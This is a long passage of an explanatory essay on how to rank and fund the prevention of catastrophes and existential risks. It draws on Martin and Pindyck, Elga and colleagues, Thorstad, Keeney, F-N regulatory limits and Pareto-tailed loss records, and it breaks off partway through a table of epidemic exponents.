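Ranking by B/K would have given the right answer here, but it isn't reliable either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with two catastrophes, one with a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and the other with a B of 36 and a K of 4. The first has the better ratio (20 against 9), but averting only the second gives a V of 7.4, against 6.4 for averting only the first or both. Finding the best set generally requires checking every possible one, which means 128 sets for seven catastrophes. The only safe shortcut is to discard any project that costs more than society would pay for it on its own.

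The model also covers programmes that only make a catastrophe less frequent. Halving the frequency halves B, but society would pay more than half of what it would pay to remove the catastrophe entirely. For example, if η is 2 and removing a catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption, halving its frequency is worth 33%.

### Many small catastrophes and one large one

The same problem arises with small projects if there are enough of them, because together they can make people much poorer even if no single one does. Suppose a society faces a long list of identical catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Every project on the list would pass the usual test. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, society should stop after 17 projects if η is 2, 9 if η is 3, and 6 if η is 4.

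A long list of small catastrophes also makes it harder to justify averting a large one. Call the large one's benefit and cost B and K, and those of each small one b and k. Society should avert the large catastrophe only if

B / log(1 + K) > b / log(1 + k)

To see why, suppose society already averts as many small catastrophes as it should. It could replace B/b of those projects with the large one and get the same total benefit. Costs multiply, so their logarithms add, and the replaced projects have a combined logarithmic cost of (B/b) × log(1 + k). The exchange is worthwhile only if log(1 + K) is less than that, which is the condition above.

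In one of Martin and Pindyck's cases, η is 4, and averting each small catastrophe is worth 1% of consumption and costs 0.5%. If a large catastrophe costs 5% to avert, then under their formula averting it must be worth at least 8.7%, compared with anything above 5% under the usual test. A society with many cheap ways to prevent moderate losses therefore has a reason to demand more from an expensive project against a rare disaster, even though no fixed budget forces it to choose.

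The usual test still works in two cases. The first is when the projects are small and few enough that their combined effect on consumption is slight, as in the county. The second is when η is 1, which economists call log utility, and then the projects can be any size. Losing a tenth of consumption then lowers welfare by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so paying for one project doesn't make the next more painful to pay for. When η is high enough, however, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

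Martin and Pindyck acknowledge another exception, suggested by a referee. If projects affected the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, each could again be judged on its own. They think this is a much less reasonable way to describe costs. A tax that pays for container inspections seems closer to taking a fixed share of consumption, though a programme that discouraged investment might slow growth.

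### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven possible catastrophes, using what they call rough numbers. The table gives their inputs, the resulting willingness to pay, and whether each catastrophe belongs in the best set.

| Catastrophe | Events per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay if η = 2 | Willingness to pay if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
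| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% (leave) | 18.0% (avert) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% (leave) |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% (leave) |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% (leave) | 2.0% (leave) |

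All seven hazards pass the usual test at both values of η, but the best set contains five when η is 2 and four when η is 4. A higher η gives more weight to the outcomes that leave people poorest, so raising it adds the climate catastrophe, which is the rarest and most severe, and drops bioterrorism and storms, which are more frequent and milder.

By the formula for V, a society that averted all seven anyway would lose the equivalent of about 1% of its consumption if η is 2, or 2% if η is 4. That is a lot of money, but errors in the inputs could matter more.

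Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that those inputs are weak. They know of no estimate of what it would cost to contain a mega-virus, so the 2% is a guess. For nuclear terrorism, one author puts the chance of an attack on the United States at about 50% in ten years, and others put it at around 5%. Martin and Pindyck average the two yearly rates, 0.07 and 0.005, and round the result to 0.04. If the lower rate is right, preventing nuclear terrorism is worth only 1.1% of consumption in their model when η is 2 and 1.6% when η is 4. Both values are below the 3% that prevention costs, so it would fail even the usual test. They assume that bioterrorism is as likely as nuclear terrorism and costs the same to prevent.

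The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from records of 2,597 disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008. The model treats every loss as permanent, but the study behind the figures found a statistically significant effect on national income ten years later only for the very largest disasters. If most countries recover from a flood within a few years, the model overstates the value of preventing floods. Its list of catastrophes to avert is therefore an illustration, as Martin and Pindyck say, but the argument for comparing whole sets of large projects doesn't depend on these numbers.

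### Risks that would each end everything

People survive the catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's calculations but are left poorer. *Existential risks* could instead wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. If an asteroid wipes out humanity, it makes little difference whether a pandemic would have done so too. The important quantity is therefore the chance of surviving all the risks, which is the product of the chances of surviving each one if the risks are independent.

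In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) derive the best way to divide a fixed budget in this situation and use it to judge the choices people make in experiments. Each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s, and an *addressability*, a, which is how much each unit of spending adds to that chance, so spending v on a risk raises the chance of surviving it to s + av. The aim is to maximize the product of these chances.

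Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. So the equal-marginal-return rule applies, with the logarithm of survival in place of expected harm. Spending on a risk raises that logarithm at a rate of a/(s + av), so the first money should go to the risk with the highest a/s, or equivalently the lowest s/a. Elga and his colleagues call s/a the "complacency" of a risk.

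Each unit spent on a risk raises its complacency by one unit, since (s + av)/a equals s/a + v. The budget should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest complacency, until its complacency matches the next lowest. Those two risks then share the money equally until they match the third, and so on until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose the unit of spending is $100 million and the whole budget is one unit. The chance of surviving the first risk is 60%, and spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance by 30 percentage points, so its ratio is 2. For the second risk, the chance is 50% and the budget would raise it by 20 points, so the ratio is 2.5. For the third, the chance is 90% and the budget would raise it by 9 points, so the ratio is 10. The first $50 million goes to the first risk, which brings its ratio up to 2.5. The first two risks then share the remaining $50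 million, and the third gets nothing.

This division raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 27% to 40.8%. Spending everything on the first risk would give 40.5%, and an even three-way split would give 36.9%.

A low chance of surviving a risk is thus a reason to spend more on it. Elga and his colleagues compare raising the chance of surviving one risk from 4% to 9% with raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%. The second improvement is eight times as large in percentage points, but it only doubles the chance of surviving both risks, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The first multiplies that chance by 2.25, to 3.6%.

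These are extremely dangerous worlds. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the chance of surviving all three risks in the paper's sample problem was below 0.1%. He thinks the real near-term risk of extinction is close to zero. When every risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is very close to one minus their sum. A funder can then put the money where it removes the most risk per dollar, regardless of how large each risk was to begin with.

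Elga agreed that the effect is small in such cases and calculated its size. If x is a small increase in the chance of surviving one risk, it raises overall survival by x times the chance of surviving the other. If the chances of surviving the two risks are 90% and 99%, the same improvement is worth 10% more when applied to the risk with the 90% chance. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more when applied to the risk with the 80% chance. Both differences are minor compared with the uncertainty about what spending on such risks would achieve. The product rule matters most to someone who believes at least one of the risks is more likely than not to kill everyone.

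Elga and his colleagues also assume that spending has no diminishing returns, which they admit is unrealistic in most cases. When returns diminish, a funder has a reason to spread the money more widely than under their formula.

### Other dangers can raise or lower the value of a project

A second catastrophe can raise the value of averting the first in Martin and Pindyck's model, but lowers it under the product rule. In the two-date example, a second catastrophe raised society's willingness to pay from 33% to 40%. Under the product rule, a programme that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving one risk raises the overall chance of survival by 10 points if humanity faces no other risk, but by only 5 points if humanity has a 50% chance of surviving a second risk.

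The two results differ because people made poorer by the other catastrophe have more need of whatever the programme saves, but if that catastrophe kills everyone, the programme has saved nothing.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, averting one catastrophe makes it harder to justify averting another. But when each risk would end everything, reducing one makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others, just as Todinov found that strengthening a component is worth more when the rest of its branch is strong. A funder therefore has to judge whether a hazard such as a pandemic would mostly impoverish people or could kill everyone. Some hazards might do either, and for those neither model is enough on its own.

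### Risk that continues in later centuries

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) extends the point about other dangers to later centuries. People who escape one cause of extinction this century still face the others, and so will their descendants. He argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction often omit this background risk.

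His main example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for an imagined $250 billion biosecurity programme that reduces the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity, if it avoided extinction, would have 10 billion people for a million years, or 10¹⁶ years of life. Using three estimates of the biological risk, they found that the programme would cost from about 13 cents to $1,600 per life-year.

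Thorstad adds a constant chance r of extinction from all causes in each century, of which b is biological. Each century that humanity survives contains 10¹² life-years, and the expected number of such centuries is about (1 − r)/r. The programme lowers the total risk to r − 0.01b in every century, so it adds

10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b)) life-years.

Since 0.01b is tiny next to r, this amounts to dividing by r squared. When r is 1%, that means multiplying by 10,000, which is also the number of centuries Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, so most of their figures barely change. When r is 20%, saving a life-year costs 400 times as much. For one of their three estimates of biological risk, the cost rises from between $18 and $50 to between $7,100 and $20,000. Thorstad estimates that the best work in global health, such as preventing malaria, costs around $100 per life-year.

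He thinks it is more realistic to assume that a programme today would reduce risk only in this century. The gain is then 10¹² × 0.01b/r. With the same estimate of biological risk, this gives $35,000 to $100,000 per life-year if r is 20%, and $1,800 to $5,000 if r is 1%.

In this last version the cost per life-year is $25 × r/b, so the programme beats the $100 benchmark if more than a quarter of the total risk is biological. Thorstad takes his 20% total from people who think humanity is in great danger, but he keeps Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures for biological risk, which never exceed 2% a century. Someone who accepts the 20% total may well reject those figures as too low, and the programme would then look much better. His general point about background risk would still hold.

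*High risk, low reward* considers total risk rather than biological risk. If each century of human existence has the same value v, and risk is r in every century, then reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When risk is higher, the same fractional reduction removes more of it, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. If projects instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, they are worth less when risk is high. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century.

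Thorstad concludes that many people in this debate may have been helping their opponents. Unless the risk of extinction later falls, a very high risk makes prevention worth the same or less, though those who warn that extinction is very likely believe it makes prevention more valuable. Prevention is still valuable, because even a share of the value of a century of life for 10 billion people is enormous. But under these assumptions, small reductions in risk can't be astronomically more valuable than anything else.

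The problem remains even if each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when r is 20%, and 495 times when r is 2%.

Thorstad considers the *time of perils* hypothesis the most plausible way out. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect about a thousand more centuries after surviving this one, compared with five if risk stayed at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk then adds 20 expected centuries instead of a tenth of one. If the danger lasts five centuries before it drops, the same cut adds about eight. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far and stay there.

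Thorstad's critics reply that he gives too little weight to the chance that he is wrong. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that criticizes Thorstad, complains that academic critics neglect uncertainty about their own models, and prefers work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who allows for a range of possible long-run extinction rates. This objection is strong because a small chance of a very long future can dominate the average. If there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 2.1 centuries, or 21 times as much as if risk were certain to stay at 20%.

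*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another reply, cites an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² people. With that many people, even a very small chance of lasting safety could outweigh every other consideration. But the 1% in the calculation above is invented, and there is no record of civilisations from which to estimate the real figure. If it were one in a million, the cut would be worth barely more than Thorstad's tenth of a century. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model that Thorstad uses by letting risk vary over time and a programme's effects last for different periods, so the model can be used to test which of these assumptions the answer depends on.

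## Whether one large loss counts for more than many small ones

Thorstad and his critics disagree about how many people a catastrophe would kill. People who agree on that number and on every probability can still disagree about whether deaths are worse when they happen all at once.

The President and Vice President of the United States don't travel together, so that no single crash can kill both. Rheinberger and Treich use this practice to explain what makes one risk more catastrophic than another. Suppose every flight has a 1% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board, which is far above the real risk but keeps the arithmetic simple.

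| Deaths | Flying together | Flying apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98.01% |
| One | 0% | 1.98% |
| Two | 1% | 0.01% |

Both plans have an expected toll of 0.02 deaths. If the leaders fly together instead of apart, half of the 1.98% chance of exactly one death shifts to two deaths and half to none. Statisticians call this a *mean-preserving spread* because it moves probability outwards without changing the average. A risk that is a mean-preserving spread of another is the more catastrophic of the two. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the less spread-out risk, so a planner who has it puts the leaders on separate planes.

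Such a planner treats each extra death in an event as worse than the one before. Suppose the harm of an event is the square of its death toll, so two deaths count as four. Flying together then has an expected harm of 0.04, and flying apart has 0.0202. Any other scale on which harm rises faster than the toll gives the same ranking. In symbols, a risk with D deaths is more catastrophic than one with D′ deaths if the two have the same mean and E[f(D)] ≤ E[f(D′)] for every concave function f.

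People sometimes have good reason to prefer a chance of many deaths to the certainty of fewer. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of them defective, though nobody knows which. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that all four live. Each person's risk is 25% either way. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, because this nearly removes the chance that any of them will be left to mourn the others.

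### Keeney's theorem

A planner may also want to share risk fairly, so that nobody is much more likely to die than anyone else. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that this aim conflicts with catastrophe aversion if people's risks are independent.

Let one person's chance of dying be p and the other's be q, with p greater than q. The planner makes the risks more equal by moving an amount t from the first person to the second, where t is no more than half the gap between them. The expected number of deaths stays at p + q. Since the risks are independent, the chance that both people die is the product of the two, which changes from pq to

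(p − t)(q + t) = pq + t(p − q − t).

The last term is positive because t is smaller than the gap, so a double death becomes more likely. Since the average number of deaths stays the same, the chance of exactly one death falls by twice as much and the chance of no deaths rises by the same amount as the chance of two, which makes the change a mean-preserving spread.

Suppose one person has a 30% risk of dying and another has a 10% risk. There is a 3% chance that both die, a 34% chance that one does and a 63% chance that neither does. If both risks become 20%, the chances are 4%, 32% and 64%.

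The result also holds in larger groups. If everyone else's risk is also independent, their deaths add a random number to the total, but the number of deaths among the first two people still has a wider spread than before. A planner who judges policies by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must therefore prefer a wider spread in that number.

For everyday hazards, the conflict is tiny. If one person has a yearly risk of death of three in a million and another has one in a million, changing both risks to two in a million adds one in a trillion to the chance that both die. Independent risks of this size hardly ever kill many people together. Catastrophes usually happen because one event, such as a dam failure, threatens everyone at once, and Keeney's proof doesn't cover that case.

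### When people's risks are linked

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, drop the assumption of independence. They imagine eight equally likely states of the world. One person dies in four of them and another in two, and if the risks are independent, both die in one. If the planner then moves some risk from the first person to the second, each dies in three of the eight states. The effect on the spread depends on how many of those states they share:

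| | Both die | One dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, independent | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| After, three shared states | 3/8 | 0 | 5/8 |
| After, one shared state | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| After, no shared states | 0 | 6/8 | 2/8 |

The three later arrangements are equally fair to the two people, but the first is more catastrophic than the original, the second is equally catastrophic, and the third is less catastrophic. Bernard and her colleagues prove that equalizing two risks increases the spread only if the correlation afterwards is above a threshold, which is −1/15 in this example. Keeney's conflict therefore remains whenever the correlation stays the same or rises, but a planner can avoid it by making the two deaths unlikely to coincide.

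New technology may do the opposite. Bernard and her colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which could make accident risks more equal by reducing the difference between good and bad drivers. But if every car uses the same software, the risks would also be more closely linked, because a bug could make all the cars crash on the same day.

With more than two people, the correlation between each pair doesn't settle the matter. In another of their examples, no two of three people's risks are correlated, either before or after a transfer. The transfer raises the variance of the death toll from 5/8 to 6/8, but it lowers the chance that all three die from 1/8 to zero. A regulator who measured catastrophe by variance would think the transfer made things worse, while one who feared losing the whole group would welcome it.

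### Which ways of adding up welfare are catastrophe averse

To compare policies, economists use a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one number. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) examines three common ones along with cost-benefit analysis. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's expected well-being. An ex ante prioritarian function gives extra weight to people whose prospects are poor, and an ex post one gives it to people who end up badly off.

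None of the four methods is catastrophe averse. Each method adds up a separate amount for every person, so the total doesn't depend on whether someone dies alone or with a thousand others. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, multiplies the expected number of deaths by a value per life, so the two leaders' travel plans get the same result.

A planner can make a formula catastrophe averse by adding up well-being within each possible outcome, applying a curve that flattens as the total rises, and only then averaging over the outcomes. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, and another decides which one of them lives. If well-being is 1 for a survivor and 0 for a victim, the average total is 1 for both tosses. After taking square roots of the totals, the first toss is worth (√2 + 0)/2, or about 0.71, while the second is still worth 1. A curve that bends the other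 way, such as the square, would favour the first toss. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a prioritarian formula that bends this way. Part of its appeal is that it favours the toss that leaves neither person worse off than the other.

The square-root rule awkwardly makes the value of a rescue depend on what happens to people the rescuers cannot help. Saving one of the two people is worth 1 if the other dies but only 0.41 if the other lives. The rule also assigns the same value to tossing a coin to decide who dies as to choosing the victim in advance, because one person survives either way.

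Adler and his colleagues find that some of the methods they examine favour equal risks and some favour smaller spreads, but none does both. Their finding doesn't rule out a formula that does both, but Keeney's argument suggests that any planner who valued both would have to trade one against the other when risks are independent.

In a simple model by Rheinberger and Treich, society can pay to make a possible loss smaller, and a catastrophe-averse planner spends more on this than a utilitarian one. But if the risk becomes more catastrophic while the average loss stays the same, the averse planner may or may not spend even more, depending on the exact shape of the curve.

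### Reasons for extra weight

A large loss can do harm beyond the deaths themselves. If both leaders die, the government may be paralysed. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid collision, and that the Maldives could not fully insure against the sinking of their islands. A town that loses most of its people may never recover, because it may lack the doctors, teachers and relatives who would help the bereaved after a smaller loss. Extinction would also prevent every later life and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

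These are good reasons to treat some large losses as worse than their death tolls suggest. They don't necessarily justify an extra weight, because an analyst can include the additional harm in the estimate of severity. Suppose a full collapse of the county's dam would kill 1,000 people and destroy the only hospital, leading to 300 more deaths. The severity is then 1,300 deaths. If the county also multiplied this by 1.3 because disasters destroy hospitals, it would get 1,690 and count the loss of the hospital twice.

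The number of deaths is a poor guide to knock-on harm, as Linnerooth-Bayer shows with an example taken from two other economists. Two drugs work equally well, but both may cause cancer, which for simplicity is always fatal. The first gives each of 1,000 patients a 1-in-1,000 chance of cancer. The second is 90% likely to be harmless and 10% likely to give each patient a 1-in-100 chance. Both drugs would cause one death on average, but the standard deviation is about 1 for the first and 3.2 for the second, so a catastrophe-averse planner would choose the first. Yet knock-on harm is no reason to avoid the second drug, because if it turned out to be dangerous, it would kill about ten people separately, and no hospital or government would collapse.

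The remaining view is that deaths are worse simply because they happen together. Linnerooth-Bayer reports the objection that this view values people's lives more if they happen to die in large numbers. She quotes the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who find it more compelling that public officials should save as many lives as possible. By that standard, ten deaths in one accident count the same as one death in each of ten accidents.

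Linnerooth-Bayer suggests that people may dislike having one event decide the fate of a whole group, with no one able to influence their own chances, rather than the size of the toll. She thinks this objection is easier to defend ethically than a dislike of large numbers, although people more often call it irrational. It would justify extra protection against a chemical plant that imposes a risk on its neighbours, but not against an equally deadly risk that the neighbours had chosen to take together.

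The double-counting objection is convincing when analysts can estimate the knock-on harm. When they can't, a weight may be a reasonable stand-in if they say what it represents and remove it once they have an estimate. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, for example, valued each life at $28 million when he estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction. Rheinberger and Treich explain that he kept this figure high to reflect the horror of extinction. Adding a separate sum for that horror would count it twice.

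### Lines on the F-N curve

Regulators have built catastrophe aversion into rules by setting limits on the F-N curve. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form of such a limit as C/n^α, where n is the number of deaths, C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and −α is the slope of the limit line on logarithmic scales.

British papers on reactor safety that followed Farmer's used a slope of −1. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of −2, with C at 0.001 a year. If both lines start from that same point, they permit these yearly frequencies:

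| Deaths in one accident | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills a single person, so it counts the same as 100 accidents with one death each. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be 10,000 times rarer, so it counts the same as 10,000 accidents with one death each. Each death in the larger accident then has 100 times the weight of a death in a single-death accident.

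The Dutch slope can be derived from a limit on the standard deviation. A Dutch technical committee on flood defences proposed keeping the expected number of deaths a year, plus three standard deviations, below a national maximum. If an accident kills n people with a small probability p, the standard deviation is about n√p. Limiting n√p is the same as limiting n²p, which gives a slope of −2. If the committee's maximum is three deaths a year and the country has 1,000 similar sites, the formula gives each site a C of 0.001, the value used in the Dutch line.

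The choice of slope can reverse the ranking of two hazards. The county's junctions and dam each cause one expected death a year. Both would far exceed the limits above, since the Dutch line is meant for industrial sites, but the amounts by which they exceed them can still be compared. With a slope of −1, the junctions rank worse. Fatal crashes there are 900 times as frequent as the line permits, while the dam exceeds the limit by at most a factor of 500, at 1,000 deaths. With a slope of −2, the junctions' factor is still 900, but the dam's rises to 500,000.

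So even a slope of −1 doesn't rank hazards by expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof by Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander that using such a line amounts to judging each option by its worst breach of the line. Repairing the dam's gate would save 0.2 lives a year, a fifth of the dam's expected harm, but the worst breach would still be at 1,000 deaths, so the dam would look no safer. Rheinberger and Treich think that fixed limits of this kind lack a sound theoretical basis. An alternative is to weight the harm of every possible accident, for example by raising its death toll to some power, and then take the average, which would include the benefit of the gate repair.

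In practice, according to TU Delft, Dutch authorities use the line as a reference when they assess a site, not as an absolute limit. They must give reasons for accepting a risk, whether it is above or below the line. The country's standards for flood defences, in force since 2017, set a tolerable probability of failure. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch policies are inconsistent, because the industrial criteria give extra weight to large death tolls while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally.

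According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009), the Netherlands and Flanders set limits on both the risk to individuals and the risk of accidents with many deaths. Britain used the risk to individuals when assessing new development near existing plants. A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish one large accident from several small ones, since each of the two leaders has a 1% chance of dying whether they fly together or apart. Germany based safety distances on reference accidents, without estimating frequencies, and left out larger accidents such as the collapse of a tank.

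TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide, reports that regulators' upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and questions the Dutch line because it is so restrictive. A difference that large is hard to explain by the hazards alone. The steeper lines are also unlikely to reflect what the public wants, since most of the surveys Rheinberger and Treich reviewed found no catastrophe aversion.

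### Very small probabilities

Giving large losses extra weight also makes very small probabilities more important. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people now alive has an expected toll of 0.008 deaths. If harm rises with the square of the death toll, as a slope of −2 implies, the same chance counts as much as 64 million separate deaths.

Even if large losses get no extra weight, a tiny chance of one can make up most of the average loss if the possible loss is large enough. If there could be 10⁵² future people, the estimate cited against Thorstad, a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of losing them all would be an expected loss of 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number alive today. Posner's smaller estimate has the same effect. He assumed a future population of 12 billion, so preventing extinction would be worth $336 quadrillion, and removing even a one-in-a-billion chance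 of it would be worth $336 million.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics. In what he called the *dismal theorem*, he argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess some heavy-tailed risks, because the result depends on extreme outcomes that people know almost nothing about. The welfare function −1/C from the example of two catastrophes shows how this can happen. Suppose consumption is normally 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of falling to a thousandth of that. Society would give up about 0.1% of its consumption to remove the risk. If consumption could instead fall to a billionth, society would give up 99.9%. The probability is the same and people would be destitute in either case, but the second outcome is a million times worse under this function.

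Much of the debate about Weitzman's theorem has therefore been about whether this kind of function makes sense when consumption is close to zero. One response is to limit how much catastrophes can contribute to the loss of welfare. Departing from expected utility doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Geiger uses a different theory of choice in *Catastrophic risk* (2024), but the value of a catastrophic risk in his model still changes disproportionately when its probability changes slightly. He treats this instability as a warning sign that can help planners identify such risks early.

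The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a more direct solution, treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. Most people already do roughly this when they cross a quiet street without considering a meteorite strike. A threshold would also stop anyone from demanding unlimited resources just by describing a large enough disaster.

However, a threshold makes decisions depend on how an analyst divides the risks. Suppose the county ignores any chance below one in a million a year, and the dam has 1,000 possible defects, each with a one-in-two-million chance a year of causing a collapse. The county ignores all the defects if the engineers list them separately, but has to act if they list "collapse from any defect", which has a chance of about one in 2,000. The period matters too, because a risk of one in two million a year is about one in 20,000 over a century.

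Another philosopher, Hayden Wilkinson, argues that refusing to let tiny chances of vast outcomes dominate means giving up a great deal of consistency. Suppose a funder can save 1,000 people for certain, or have a 99.9% chance of saving a million. The second option looks better, a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion looks better still, and so on. If each step multiplies the number saved by 1,000 and the probability by 0.999, then after 20,000 steps the funder has about two chances in a billion of saving a number of people with some 60,000 digits. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends with something better than the starting point, this gamble must be better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

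To avoid that conclusion, the funder must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better. If the funder rejects a step, then at some point no increase in the number of people saved can make up for lowering the probability by a thousandth. If the funder denies that improvements always add up, it could make a series of trades that each seemed worthwhile and end up with something worse than it started with.

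Wilkinson accepts the gamble rather than these consequences. Someone who finds the gamble absurd can reasonably treat the argument as a reason to doubt one of its premises. The example also assumes that the funder knows the probabilities exactly, but a real estimate of two in a billion is probably less reliable than the calculation behind it.

For an ordinary safety regulator, the more pressing problem is that many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 sites had a one-in-two-million chance a year of an accident with 1,000 or more deaths, every site would fall below a threshold of one in a million a year, but the country could expect such an accident about every 2,000 years. The threshold would also conflict with the Dutch industrial line, which limits accidents of this size to a frequency of one in a billion a year.

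## What records of past losses show about rare events

Regulators could not check a frequency of one in a billion a year by counting accidents. Counting works for the county's road junctions, where a few years of crash records give a fair estimate of crashes over the next few years. But when a handful of events cause most of the harm, the average of even a long list of past losses can be badly wrong, and it is usually too low.

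### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*, also called a power law. For any loss x above some minimum size m, the chance that an event causes a loss of at least x is (m/x)^α. On logarithmic scales, the exceedance curve is a straight line, like the regulators' limit lines, with a slope of −α. A higher α therefore makes very large losses much rarer.

When α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). Events above any larger size x follow the same distribution with x in place of m, so their average is x/m times as large. The largest fraction p of events begins at the size where (m/x)^α equals p, which makes x/m equal to p^(−1/α). These events are a fraction p of the total, and each does on average p^(−1/α) times the usual harm. Their share of all harm is therefore

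p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1−1/α).

| α | Share of all harm from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 4.6% |

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman derives the same formula for wealth and explains that the distribution's average is infinite when α is 1 or less. Any real list of losses still has a finite average, but that average will vary enormously from one list to another and tends to grow as the list gets longer.

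### Why a short record usually understates the average

Suppose α is 1.1 and the record contains 20 events. There is an 82% chance that none of them is among the largest 1% of all events. The record's average will then typically be about a third of the true one, because it leaves out the events that cause 66% of the harm. In the other 18% of cases, the record includes at least one of these events, and its average is about four times the true one. The errors cancel out over many such records, but a planner has only one, and its average is probably too low. If α were 3, missing the largest 1% would lower the average by only about 4%.

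The worst loss on record is a poor guide to how large the next record loss will be. In *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, Cooke and Nieboer (2011) calculate the chance that the largest loss on a list is at least twice the second largest. For a normal distribution, the chance is 23% with ten observations and 0.2% with a hundred. For a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, it is 50% however long the list is. Hurricane Andrew was the costliest American hurricane, at $41.5 billion in 2011 prices, until Hurricane Katrina cost $91 billion in 2005.

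Cooke and Nieboer report that the actuaries who set premiums for the American government's flood insurance gave the 2005 losses a weight of 1% in their historical average, to keep them from overwhelming the record of earlier years. That weight is right if such a year comes once a century. If it comes once in thirty years, the weight should be about 3.3%, and the premiums are too low.

The frequency of rare events is also hard to estimate. Velasco, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *High-Impact Low-Probability Events Are Even More Important Than It Is Usually Assumed*, compare two places with 200 years of records. One had 20 major floods, so its estimated frequency is 10% a year, and the other had two, which gives 1%. Adding two standard errors raises the first figure to 14% and the second to 2.4%. They recommend using these higher figures to set priorities, which would rank rare hazards higher.

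This rule is for preparing for the worst case. It doesn't show that the expected harm is higher, because the true frequency could also be well below 1%. The formula is unreliable for so few events, since subtracting two standard errors gives a negative frequency. An exact calculation puts the upper limit for two floods at about 3.6%.

### Epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks

Researchers have fitted curves like these to several long records. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) measures the intensity of 395 epidemics as deaths per year divided by world population. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses total deaths in 72 epidemics going back to the plague of Athens. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts battle deaths, and *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset,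 Young and Gleditsch, 2007) counts deaths in individual attacks.

All four papers used maximum likelihood, which finds the curve that makes the recorded losses most probable. The two on wars and terrorism give an exponent that is 1 larger than α because it describes the probability of each exact size. The table shows α for these papers too.

| Hazard | Record | Range of the power law | α |
|---|---|---|---|
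| Epidemics, by intensity (Marani and colleagues) | 1600–1945, 182 with known death tolls | Above about 0.03 deaths per 1,000 people a year | 0.71 |
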